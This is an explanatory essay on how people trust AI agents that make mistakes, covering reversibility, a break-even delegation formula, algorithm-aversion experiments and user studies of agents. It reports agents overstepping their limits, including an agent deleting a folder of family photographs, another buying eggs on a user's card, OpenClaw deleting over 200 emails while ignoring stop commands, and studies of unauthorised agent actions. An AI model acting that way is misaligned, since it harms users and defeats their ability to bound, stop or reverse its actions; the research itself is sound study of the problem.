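# Trust in AI agents that make mistakes, and how the ability to undo their actions affects decisions to deploy them

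## Trust, instruction-following and reversibility: the terms and a break-even calculation

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a large language model, that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Each of these actions is a tool call. People give an agent a goal in ordinary language and let it choose most of the steps. They first have to judge whether it will do what they asked within the limits they set, and what will happen if it does not.

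A shop owner needs to sort her desktop folder and answer a customer about a late order, and an agent could do both jobs about equally well. If it files an invoice in the wrong place, she can move it back, but if it promises the customer a refund that the shop does not give, he has already read the promise and she can't undo that. Most people would hand over the folder first. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, built a laboratory study around nearly this contrast, with a search through a folder as a reversible task and an email to a professor as an irreversible one.

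The instruction "Tidy my folder" is less safe than it looks, though, because it covers both moving files, which is easy to undo, and deleting them, which may not be. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems that act for people. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

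### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for trust in AI agents comes from older work on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance, in their account, is what the person then does. With AI agents, reliance means delegating a task, accepting the result without reading it, or leaving the agent to run unwatched.

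Trust influences whether people rely on automation but doesn't determine it. Lee and See give the case of an operator who trusts the automation but leaves it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, someone with a deadline tonight may rely on an agent she half distrusts. So a questionnaire about trust and a log of what users did are evidence about different things. A user who stops reviewing each action may have come to trust the agent, or she may trust her backups or be tired of reviewing.

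Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the resulting behaviours misuse, meaning overreliance, and disuse, meaning neglect, or more plainly, overuse and underuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overused their automated navigation. When it malfunctioned, nobody stepped in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills underused automation by rejecting controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

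Two more of Lee and See's ideas apply well to agents. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions rather than the whole system. The shop owner's trust is functionally specific if she lets the agent search her files freely but doesn't let it delete any. *Resolution* is how precisely her trust reflects differences in capability. Her resolution is poor if she trusts an agent that fails once in fifty tasks about as much as one that fails once in five hundred. When failures could cause large losses, that difference in failure rate can decide whether delegating is worthwhile.

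### How an agent fails an instruction

Instruction-following means doing what the user asked within the limits the user set. Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old drafts". The agent might misunderstand her, taking "old" to mean anything from before January when she meant superseded versions. It might understand her but do the job badly, skipping half the subfolders or deleting a final contract whose name resembles a draft's. Or it might delete exactly the right files and then, to free more space, empty the recycle bin and uninstall a program. This last failure is overreach, which means going beyond what the user authorised, even to serve her goal.

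Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures from records of their runs, separates an agent that misunderstands the user's intent from one that departs from the instruction or plan. It counts both missed steps and unnecessary extra steps as departures. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues for treating extra actions separately because their risk concerns authorisation, not capability. An agent can finish the stated task and still do damage through reasonable-looking steps that nobody authorised. Wang and colleagues record a mild example in which a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31.

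Users rarely list what is off limits, so someone has to infer the boundary. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests agents against the user's "effective mandate", the scope of action that a reasonable user would take themselves to have authorised. Its grading instructions call for separate scores for how far the agent went past the mandate and for the consequences of the unauthorised actions, including whether anyone can reverse them. This separation seems right, because an agent that reformats an unrelated file and one that wipes a database have both overreached, but wiping the database does much more harm.

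The kind of failure also affects where a person should look for it. A misunderstanding often shows in a plan the agent presents before it starts. Bad execution shows when someone checks the result. Overreach can cause damage where the user had no reason to look, even if the requested result looks perfect.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens in everyday use. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents departing from what users expected. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the reports, departures from an agreed or expected course 11.5%, work outside the task 7.5%, and consequential steps taken without asking 4.2%. These are shares of complaints, not error rates, because the number of tasks that went well is unknown. In *SNARE* (2026), coding agents took unauthorised actions in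 19.51% of harmless tasks, but the researchers built the scenarios to elicit such actions, so this is not an everyday error rate either.

### What can be undone, and when a control acts

An action is reversible if someone with the authority to restore the earlier state can do so in full, as when renaming a private file. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The person or agent concerned must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet only the first condition, which is partly why they don't think an undo command is enough reason to let an agent act alone.

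An action is compensable if nobody can erase it but a further action, at a known cost, makes up for it. A shop that charges a card twice can refund one payment; the statement still shows both, and the customer accepts the outcome as equivalent. An action is irreversible when neither remedy is possible. Emailing one customer's confidential prices to another is like this, since deleting the sent message does nothing about what the recipient has read. (Waghmare and Sufi's full scheme has five levels, with others for actions that change nothing and for recoveries that need outside help.)

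These classes describe how recoverable a mistake is, not how severe it is. A compensable mistake can do serious harm before the compensation arrives, and an irreversible one can be trivial, like a typo in a sent email.

Users can control an agent before, during or after an action. *Approval* comes before an action, when the agent asks the user to allow or refuse it. *Interruption* is an attempt to stop the agent while it is working. *Rollback* comes afterwards and returns files, data or an application to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint. Wang and colleagues describe the same sequence as the user's ability to bound, stop and reverse what an agent does, and the incidents they report include failures at every stage. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw, an open-source agent, begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. Her repeated stop commands had no effect, and she could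 not halt it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Wang and colleagues point out that reversal depends on what the action left intact, so someone has to arrange for it before the agent runs. Improving the interface later cannot remove this limit. For the email to the customer, the useful controls all apply before it is sent.

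### A break-even calculation

Horvitz treated a related choice in 1999, long before language models could act. In Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the question was when an automated assistant should act and when it should leave the matter to its user, and he argued that it should weigh the expected cost of each. A person deciding whether to delegate can do a similar sum:

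Expected net value per task = *B* − *p*[*qr* *c* + (1 − *qr*)*L*]

- *B* is the benefit of handing over the task, after subtracting the time spent on checking.
- *p* is the chance that the agent makes a harmful error.
- *q* is the chance that someone notices the error in time.
- *r* is the chance that recovery then works.
- *c* is the cost of an error that someone repairs.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody repairs.

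The expression inside the brackets is the average cost of one error. With probability *qr*, someone notices the error and repairs it successfully, at cost *c*. Otherwise, the error causes the full loss *L*. The formula deliberately simplifies by assuming a single kind of error and a fixed loss. It does not come from a published study, and the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the benefit is $10, the chance of an error is 2%, a repaired error costs $20 and an unrepaired one costs $5,000. If people notice every error and every recovery works, errors cost an average of 0.02 × 20 = $0.40 per task, and delegating is worth $9.60. If they notice only nine errors in ten, and recovery works eight times in ten, *qr* is 0.72 and the average error costs 0.72 × 20 + 0.28 × 5,000 = $1,414.40. With a 2% chance of error, that is about $28.30 per task, so delegating loses about $18.30.

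Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even point:

*qr* = (*L* − *B*/*p*) / (*L* − *c*) = (5,000 − 500) / (5,000 − 20) ≈ 0.90

| Errors noticed (*q*) | Recoveries that work (*r*) | *qr* | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | +$9.60 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | −$0.11 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.90 | −$0.36 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | −$18.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 | −$40.20 |
| 0% | any | 0.00 | −$90.00 |

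An undo feature improves only *r*. It has no value in the last row. In the third row, undo works every time, but delegating still loses a little because one error in ten goes unseen.

Reversibility matters less when the possible loss is small or the agent is very reliable. If the worst loss is below *B*/*p*, here $500, delegating is worthwhile even with no undo, as with a misfiled invoice. With $5,000 at stake and no recovery possible, the error rate would have to fall below one in 500.

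*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation with measured data from an experiment in which consultants worked with GPT-4 on a task chosen to lie beyond that model's abilities. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes, but their rate of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is now an old model and was advising here, not acting, but the trade-off between time saved and errors to undo has the same form for agents.

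The formula treats its quantities as independent, but they probably are not. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate described failures in 23 categories. The users generally expected the categories they judged more severe to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. If the opinions are right, *q* tends to be lower where *L* is higher, so an average rate of noticing overstates how often people notice the most severe failures.

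Noticing errors also depends on trust. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers checked drafts with a true error rate of 30%, and those told that the rate was 3% checked less and let more errors through. Human reviewers may behave differently, though they have the same incentive to check less when they expect few errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models the same decision mathematically, treats the cost of checking as a separate term, whereas the formula above includes it in *B*.

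As for *r*, a recovery can remove the error and still fail the user. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, counts a repair only if the error is gone and everything that should have stayed the same did. A rollback that removed a colleague's work along with the agent's mistake would not pass. Complete recovery also requires the original task to succeed and, in the customer-service tasks, the agent to have told the user about the error.

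Public records cannot supply values for *q* or *r*. Wang and colleagues coded 152 of their 695 incidents as errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people, and 42 as cases without effective repair. They warn that such counts describe what people reported, not how often failures occur. An error that nobody notices is unlikely to reach an incident database. People therefore tend to guess, and an optimistic guess produces false confidence, the belief that a control will prevent or repair a harm when it will not. In the worked example, a user who assumes that undo always saves her expects to gain $9.60 from a task that loses her $18.30.

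## How people's trust changes when an algorithm or agent makes a mistake

The break-even calculation requires an error rate, *p*, which most people have to guess from the mistakes they happen to see. They may overreact to one mistake and stop delegating work that was worth delegating, or miss mistakes and keep delegating work that loses them money. Psychologists studied this problem with simple forecasting formulas well before people could delegate to AI agents. In their experiments, unlike in most observations of agents in use, the researchers knew how accurate both the machine and the person were, so they could tell when distrust was costing people money.

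### Abandoning a forecaster after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a model to make the same forecasts from the same facts.

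The researchers split the participants at random into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or their own to determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

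Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people betting on their own forecasts. A majority of people who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with a minority of those who had. The table shows the share who bet on the model in this study and in a larger online one, where participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers.

| What people saw before betting | Business-school applicants | Airline passengers |
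|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Dietvorst and his co-authors show these shares only as bars in a chart. The counts come from two teaching texts, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which reran the original tests on the team's data and got the same results. This rules out arithmetic errors, but it doesn't replicate the finding with new participants. The airline study replicated the same team's smaller study of 410 people. The team ran the larger study because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and they wanted to be sure the finding was not due to chance.

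The size of the effect varies between tasks. Seeing the model's forecasts reduced the share of people who bet on it from 64% to 24% in the admissions task, but only from 57% to 43% in the airline task, where people's own errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing their own errors made no detectable difference in either task.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, and the model did better for 610 of them (82%). Even these 610 were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Pride in their own forecasts was not the only reason. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model err still made them more likely to choose the stranger's.

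Participants' own estimates help explain why they relied on the model less well after watching it. In the admissions study, people who had seen nothing guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The model's earnings imply that the true figure was about 18%, so watching it made their trust better calibrated, in Lee and See's terms. Their reliance still became worse because they overestimated their own forecasting, which they thought would be that accurate 33% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%.

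On average, people who saw both sets of results still thought the model was slightly better, guessing 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, but 77% of them bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in the confidence ratings across the studies. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters picked the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would bet on it.

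People may drop a model after it makes a mistake because they expect it to repeat the mistake, while they expect a person to learn from one. In exploratory questions, participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though the ratings don't show whether this belief caused participants to bet as they did. The data don't support another possible explanation, that people hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human can produce one. Participants in every group thought the model more likely than a person to be exactly right.

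The studies also had no group that watched a model make no mistakes, so they compare seeing an imperfect performance with seeing no performance at all. Some participants may have reacted less to individual errors than to learning that the whole task was harder than they had imagined. The errors were also routine and low-stakes, and no one lost personal files such as photographs.

### When people prefer the algorithm

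Most people in the control groups chose the model, so these results don't show a general dislike of machines, although they have given "algorithm aversion" that reputation. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They cite earlier experiments in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an "expert system" than when they thought it came from a human. That preference persisted after people saw the system err, so a visible mistake doesn't always lead people to reject a system.

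In three experiments, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) asked 841 people to choose between algorithms and humans to make financial or romantic decisions for them. The options differed in how much control they left the participant and how much benefit they offered. Participants showed little sign of a default aversion to algorithms. They traded control against benefit, and weighed the two differently depending on the context. Schaap and colleagues also point out that in some earlier studies, participants received less information about the algorithm's accuracy or expertise than about the human's, which makes people more likely to choose the human.

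Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: whether people like algorithms before they have any evidence about them, and how they react after seeing one fail. The 2015 studies address the second. They support a fairly narrow conclusion, that people may stop using an algorithm after seeing it make an error if a human alternative is available, even a worse one. The older logic-problem experiments suggest that this depends on the task. Someone using an agent often has only one alternative, doing the job herself, and she may put up with more mistakes if the job is tedious, though the forecasting studies don't show how many more.

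### Letting people adjust the forecasts

The same three researchers then looked for a way to keep people using an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants forecast real high-school students' percentile scores on a standardised maths test. The researchers told everyone at the start that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants in the first two studies knew that the model made mistakes but had not seen it make any.

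The first study had 288 participants and four conditions. In the first condition, people chose between the model's 20 forecasts, unchanged, and their own, and only 32% chose the model. In the second, anyone who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In the third, they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, and 73% chose it. In the fourth, people didn't have to choose, but saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as much or as little as they liked. People who could not change the model's forecasts made larger errors on average than any other group and earned less, mainly because so many of them had rejected the model.

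The second study asked how much control people need. It had 816 online participants:

| What people could do if they chose the model | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 47% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The three groups who could adjust the forecasts did not differ detectably. The average error was 17.5 percentiles, so even a perfect adjustment of 2 percentiles would leave most of a typical error in place. Yet a limit of 2 attracted nearly as many people as a limit of 10. On average, people also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by 1.33 percentiles when the limit was 2 and by 5 when it was 10.

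The third study, with 818 people, comes closest to showing whether people will keep using a model after it makes mistakes. For the first ten students, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been and how much they had earned, and chose a method for ten more students.

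Only 11% to 19% of people in each group chose to rely entirely on their own judgment. The rest used the model in some form, most often with adjustments. Among those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. Having some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. However, the people required to use the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had received no feedback on how badly they would have done.

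In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts freely made larger errors than those who chose limited adjustment or left the model alone. The free adjusters were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, while the other two groups were off by about the same amount, 17.9 and 18.2 respectively. People who relied on themselves were off by 24.5. The free adjusters also strayed further from the model than the limited adjusters did, but people picked their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

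People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles. This raised the share choosing an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%.

### How adjusting differs from undoing

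Suppose the shop owner's agent predicts sales of 80 candles next week and prepares an order for 80. She adjusts the output if she changes the order to 70 before the agent sends it, and she undoes the action if she cancels the order the morning after it goes out. Either way she makes the final decision, and that may make her comfortable handing over the job.

When she adjusts the figure of 80, nothing has happened yet, so she has to doubt it without knowing how many candles will sell. Undo lets her wait to see part of the result, but she must notice the mistake in time and the supplier must still accept a cancellation. In the earlier formula, adjusting can lower *p*, the chance of a harmful error, while undo raises *r*, the chance that recovery works. Adjusting also works for actions that nobody can reverse, such as the email to the customer.

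The adjustment experiments suggest that people respond strongly to having some control and only weakly to how much control they have. No condition let participants undo anything, so the experiments don't show that people delegate more when they can undo. If people respond to undo in the same way, they would delegate nearly as much to an agent with a weak undo button as to one with a complete recovery system.

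In the forecasting tasks this was useful, because the model was better than the people and using it improved their results. But an agent may not be better than the people who delegate to it. In the previous section's worked example, a control that reassured people but repaired far fewer than 90% of errors would lead them to delegate at a loss.

### Planning and supervising an AI agent

A forecasting model only gives the user a number, but an agent makes a plan and then carries it out, so users can intervene at either stage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether intervening helps users judge when to trust the agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and acted in a simulation, so no real money moved.

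The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, in four groups of 60 to 64. Two groups could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the other two had to accept the plan as it was. Within each pair, one group supervised the agent as it worked and, before each action, could let it proceed, give feedback or specify a different action. The other group saw only the automatic result.

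Each participant worked through six tasks. People in a pilot study had rated three of them (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) as riskier than the other three (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). The agent's initial plans for the riskier tasks all contained flaws, while its plans for the others were all correct, so any difference in results between the two groups of tasks could come from the quality of the plans rather than the risk.

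The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Supervised only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
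| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, involving people made no reliable difference to accuracy, but it clearly helped or hurt in a few tasks. These tasks are more informative than the average.

### How a plausible plan misleads

The currency task required two transactions, buying 10,000 euros with dollars and then selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan put both in a single step. Because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, it never carried out one of the transactions. The plan looked complete to someone checking it against the request. To spot the fault, they had to remember how the agent carried out plans, which He and colleagues had explained in a tutorial but which was easy to forget.

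Participants could fix the problem by splitting the step in two, and a few did. Supervising the agent without being able to edit the plan did not help, because the interface had no way to add the missing step. A person who approves actions one at a time can catch a wrong action, but may never be prompted about an action the agent leaves out.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent then tended to select an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervision significantly raised the success rate, from 6% to 23%, when the plan was fixed, but most supervised attempts still failed. People had to notice the mismatch themselves by rereading a long request that included dates, sights and hotel prices.

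In the alarm task, the agent's plan was already right, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time without help. When people could edit the plan but not supervise the agent, the success rate fell to 75%, evidently because of the editing. After He and colleagues excluded the attempts in which editing had made the plan worse, the rate in that group was 94%. People also worsened the plans for the flights, the trip and the television repair.

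This resembles what happened when people could adjust forecasts freely. Letting people intervene helps only when they can tell which outputs need changing, because otherwise they will change good plans along with bad ones.

### Whether involvement improved trust

To measure this, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan the researchers had graded as perfect, or did not trust any other plan. In all four groups, 50% or 51% of answers were calibrated.

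That is a poor score, because with three perfect plans and three flawed ones, a person who answered yes every time would get 50%. The task-by-task results show that people who could not edit the plans came close to doing this. Those who also did not supervise trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the correct ones 87% of the time. For those who did supervise, the figures were 89% and 87%. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution, meaning that it hardly varied with the quality of the plans.

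He and colleagues suggest that the plans were too plausible. They were well organised, covered most of the request and read fluently. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." This explanation seems likely, but the experiment did not test it, since nobody saw an equally flawed plan that looked worse. Laziness is probably not the main reason, because 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who supervised changed at least one action.

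The measure is somewhat harsh. The researchers considered the credit card plan flawed, but the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so a participant could reasonably trust that plan and still lose the point. The trip plan was graded perfect but nearly always led to a wrong result. The scores therefore show that people could not recognise how the researchers had graded the plans, which is not quite the same as being unable to predict whether the agent would succeed.

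A second measure avoids part of this difficulty by comparing people's trust in the execution with whether the result was correct. Scores were better, at 64% to 66%, but supervising the agent made no significant difference. For the trip, where most attempts failed, no group scored above 42%, so most people misjudged the result even when they had watched the agent produce it.

People who edited the agent's plans were less confident in the plans, and those who supervised its execution were less confident in the execution. Both kinds of involvement added mental work. Neither made people's trust more accurate or significantly changed their overall trust in the agent, as measured by a questionnaire at the end. People who said they knew automatic assistants well tended to have slightly worse calibrated trust in the results (a correlation of −0.20).

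The danger here is that people trust the agent too much, the opposite of the problem in the forecasting studies. Participants in the 2015 studies saw the true answer after every forecast, so they couldn't miss the model's errors, and many stopped using a model that forecast better than they did. People had no such answer to compare with the agent's plans, and they kept trusting plans that would fail. How visible errors are may therefore matter as much to trust as how often they happen. In the formula, a low *q*, the chance that anyone notices an error, makes recovery less likely and also leads people to underestimate *p*.

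### Recovering trust, and disregarded instructions

He and colleagues infer from earlier research that trust may fall sharply once people discover that a convincing output was wrong. Their experiment did not track how participants' trust changed after they discovered an error, or whether it later recovered. The 2015 forecasting studies recorded a single choice after a run of errors, so they don't show how long the aversion lasts. In the third adjustment study, people kept using a model after bad news about its accuracy. This shows that they relied on it, but they might have done so because they trusted it again or because they trusted their own adjustments.

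None of these experiments compares mistakes caused by incompetence with mistakes caused by disregarding an instruction. A forecasting formula receives no instructions to disregard. The agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* failed to do what people asked when it dropped a transaction or chose the wrong itinerary, but these look like failures of competence, and nobody asked the participants whether they saw them differently.

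There is reason to expect people to react differently when an agent disobeys an instruction than when it does a task badly. If an agent gets a spreadsheet formula wrong, a shop owner learns something about its skill with spreadsheets and can still let it sort her files. If it deletes a folder after she told it to delete nothing, she learns that it may not follow her instructions, which she relies on for every task. She might then trust it less with all of them, and restoring the folder might do little to change that. Or she may see a lost folder the same way whether the agent disobeyed her or just made an error, and stop worrying once she has it back.

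An experiment could tell these apart by having two agents delete the same folder, one because it misread the folder's name and the other despite an explicit instruction to leave that folder alone. Half the participants in each group would get the folder back. The researchers would need to record both how much people say they trust the agent and which tasks they would give it next.

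## Students who let an agent send an email they could not recall

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent's payments and bookings were simulated. Pochampally and colleagues gave their participants a working agent, and one of the tasks was to send a professor an email that could not be recalled. They had only 20 participants, and the tasks differed in more than reversibility. Still, few other researchers have asked the same people to judge reversible and irreversible work by the same agent.

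### Five tasks for one agent

The agent was OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages. (It is also the agent that deleted the Meta director's emails.) The researchers picked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 students who had answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, and 12 had used tools that act on the user's behalf, though mostly just a few times. None had used OpenClaw or anything like it. Before they started, 15 said they were worried about security and unintended actions.

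Each session lasted about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account. The students used OpenClaw for five tasks in a fixed order. It searched a folder of mixed papers for a tuition deadline, then used meeting notes and project files to write and send an email asking a professor for clarification. Next, it compared three internship offers and planned two days around assignments, a work shift and exam preparation. Finally, it identified the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing.

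After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. The table gives the researchers' labels for the tasks and the average ratings on three of the scales.

| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Label | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
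| Email a professor | Moderate | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | Low | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | Low | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | Moderate | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out in all three ratings. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large across the five tasks, either in trust (p = 0.003) or in the wish to be asked (p < 0.001). The students agreed more about when they wanted to be asked than about when they trusted the agent. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement on the ranking of the tasks) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.44 for the wish to be asked and 0.20 for trust.

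Pochampally and colleagues compared the tasks in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. Students trusted the agent less with the email than with the deadline search, the internships or the submission check. The effects were large (r between 0.57 and 0.64, where 0.5 is conventionally large). Average trust was also well above the email's for the schedule, but the researchers do not list that difference as significant. How much students wanted to be asked differed between the email and every other task, with effects above 0.75.

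A trust rating of 3.10 is still slightly above the middle of the scale, so the students were lukewarm about the agent rather than hostile to it. There were no significant differences between tasks in their ratings of how much supervision the agent needed, how well they had understood what it was about to do, or how much they wanted to check the result. A study of 20 people could easily miss modest differences, but the ratings suggest that the students mainly wanted the agent to stop once, just before it sent the email.

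### Whether trust depends on the task

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust to each task, not to the agent as a whole. But trust ratings for the four tasks other than the email were all between 3.80 and 3.95, so nearly all of the variation comes from the email. "Calibrate" is also too strong a word if it means what Lee and See mean by it, a match between trust and what the system can do, because the researchers didn't measure how reliable OpenClaw was at each task. The success ratings are the students' own opinions.

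The students compared internships straight after the email, though, and their trust rose to 3.95, the highest of the session. Whatever bothered them about the email did not make them trust the agent less with the next job. This fits well with Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, in which trust attaches to particular functions. Because OpenClaw sent the email as instructed, the study can't rule out the possibility, raised in the previous section, that an agent that disregards an instruction loses trust on all tasks.

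Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which could explain some of the differences. Growing familiarity or tiredness would tend to push ratings steadily up or down, but the ratings dipped only at the second task. Novelty is harder to rule out, because the email was the first thing the students saw this agent do outside their own folder, and a later email might have bothered them less. A single session cannot show whether students would still want to be asked after weeks of use without problems.

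### Regret about work done acceptably

The researchers call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, which means wishing an agent had waited for a final check even though it did the job acceptably. They distinguish it from disappointment at a bad result and from *automation surprise*, a term from research on aircraft cockpits for the confusion pilots feel when an automatic system does something correct that they did not expect. The students were not confused in this way, because they understood that the agent had sent an email.

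All 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but argued that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them, because the student might have wanted to add or omit some context. This is a good reason, and it has little to do with the agent's competence. People often don't know exactly what they want to say until they see a draft, so a preview can reveal a gap in the instruction as well as a mistake in carrying it out.

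The unanimity is less impressive than it sounds, because the students were asked about the most confusing or risky part of the task, and an email going out unseen is the obvious answer. Nobody asked them whether they regretted delegating the email or would do so again. The rating of 4.65 measures how they wanted the agent to behave, and they could have given it while being quite content with how things turned out.

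The emails also varied in quality. Ratings of their success averaged 3.70 but were widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Pochampally and colleagues report that most of the students found the content adequate or good, but those who didn't had reason to wish they had seen it before it was sent. Poor quality may also partly explain the low trust rating. The email scored 1.10 points lower than the submission check on success and 0.70 lower on trust. Poor quality is a less convincing explanation for why students wanted to be asked first, because the schedule was also rated less successful than the remaining three tasks, yet students felt little need to approve it.

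Despite their discomfort, none of the students ruled out using the agent. Seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks, and nine said they would use it only for personal tasks with little at risk. As safeguards, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

### Whether the agent overreached

Pochampally and colleagues describe the email as an action beyond what the students would have authorised. This is debatable, because the written scenario asked for an email to be drafted and sent, and the students passed this on to the agent. A human assistant who sent a letter when asked to would not normally have exceeded her instructions. "Send it" can imply "once I've seen it", at least when a new assistant is writing to someone important, and most of the students may have meant this. But then the instruction was ambiguous, and calling the email overreach makes it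 sound as if the agent crossed a clear line.

The schedule task contains a better example of overreach. OpenClaw saved a file to the student's directory without being asked and, one student complained, without mentioning it. Eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. Yet trust in the agent for that task stayed at 3.85, and the wish to be asked first was only 2.55.

The students reacted strongly to the email, which they had requested but could not recall, and only mildly to the schedule, which they had not requested but could easily delete. If delegation regret depended only on authorisation, the schedule should have bothered them more. The comparison is rough, since the schedule was harmless and 12 of the students may not have noticed or minded it. But it suggests that the consequences of an action matter to people at least as much as whether they authorised it.

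### Irreversibility, stakes and the missing preview

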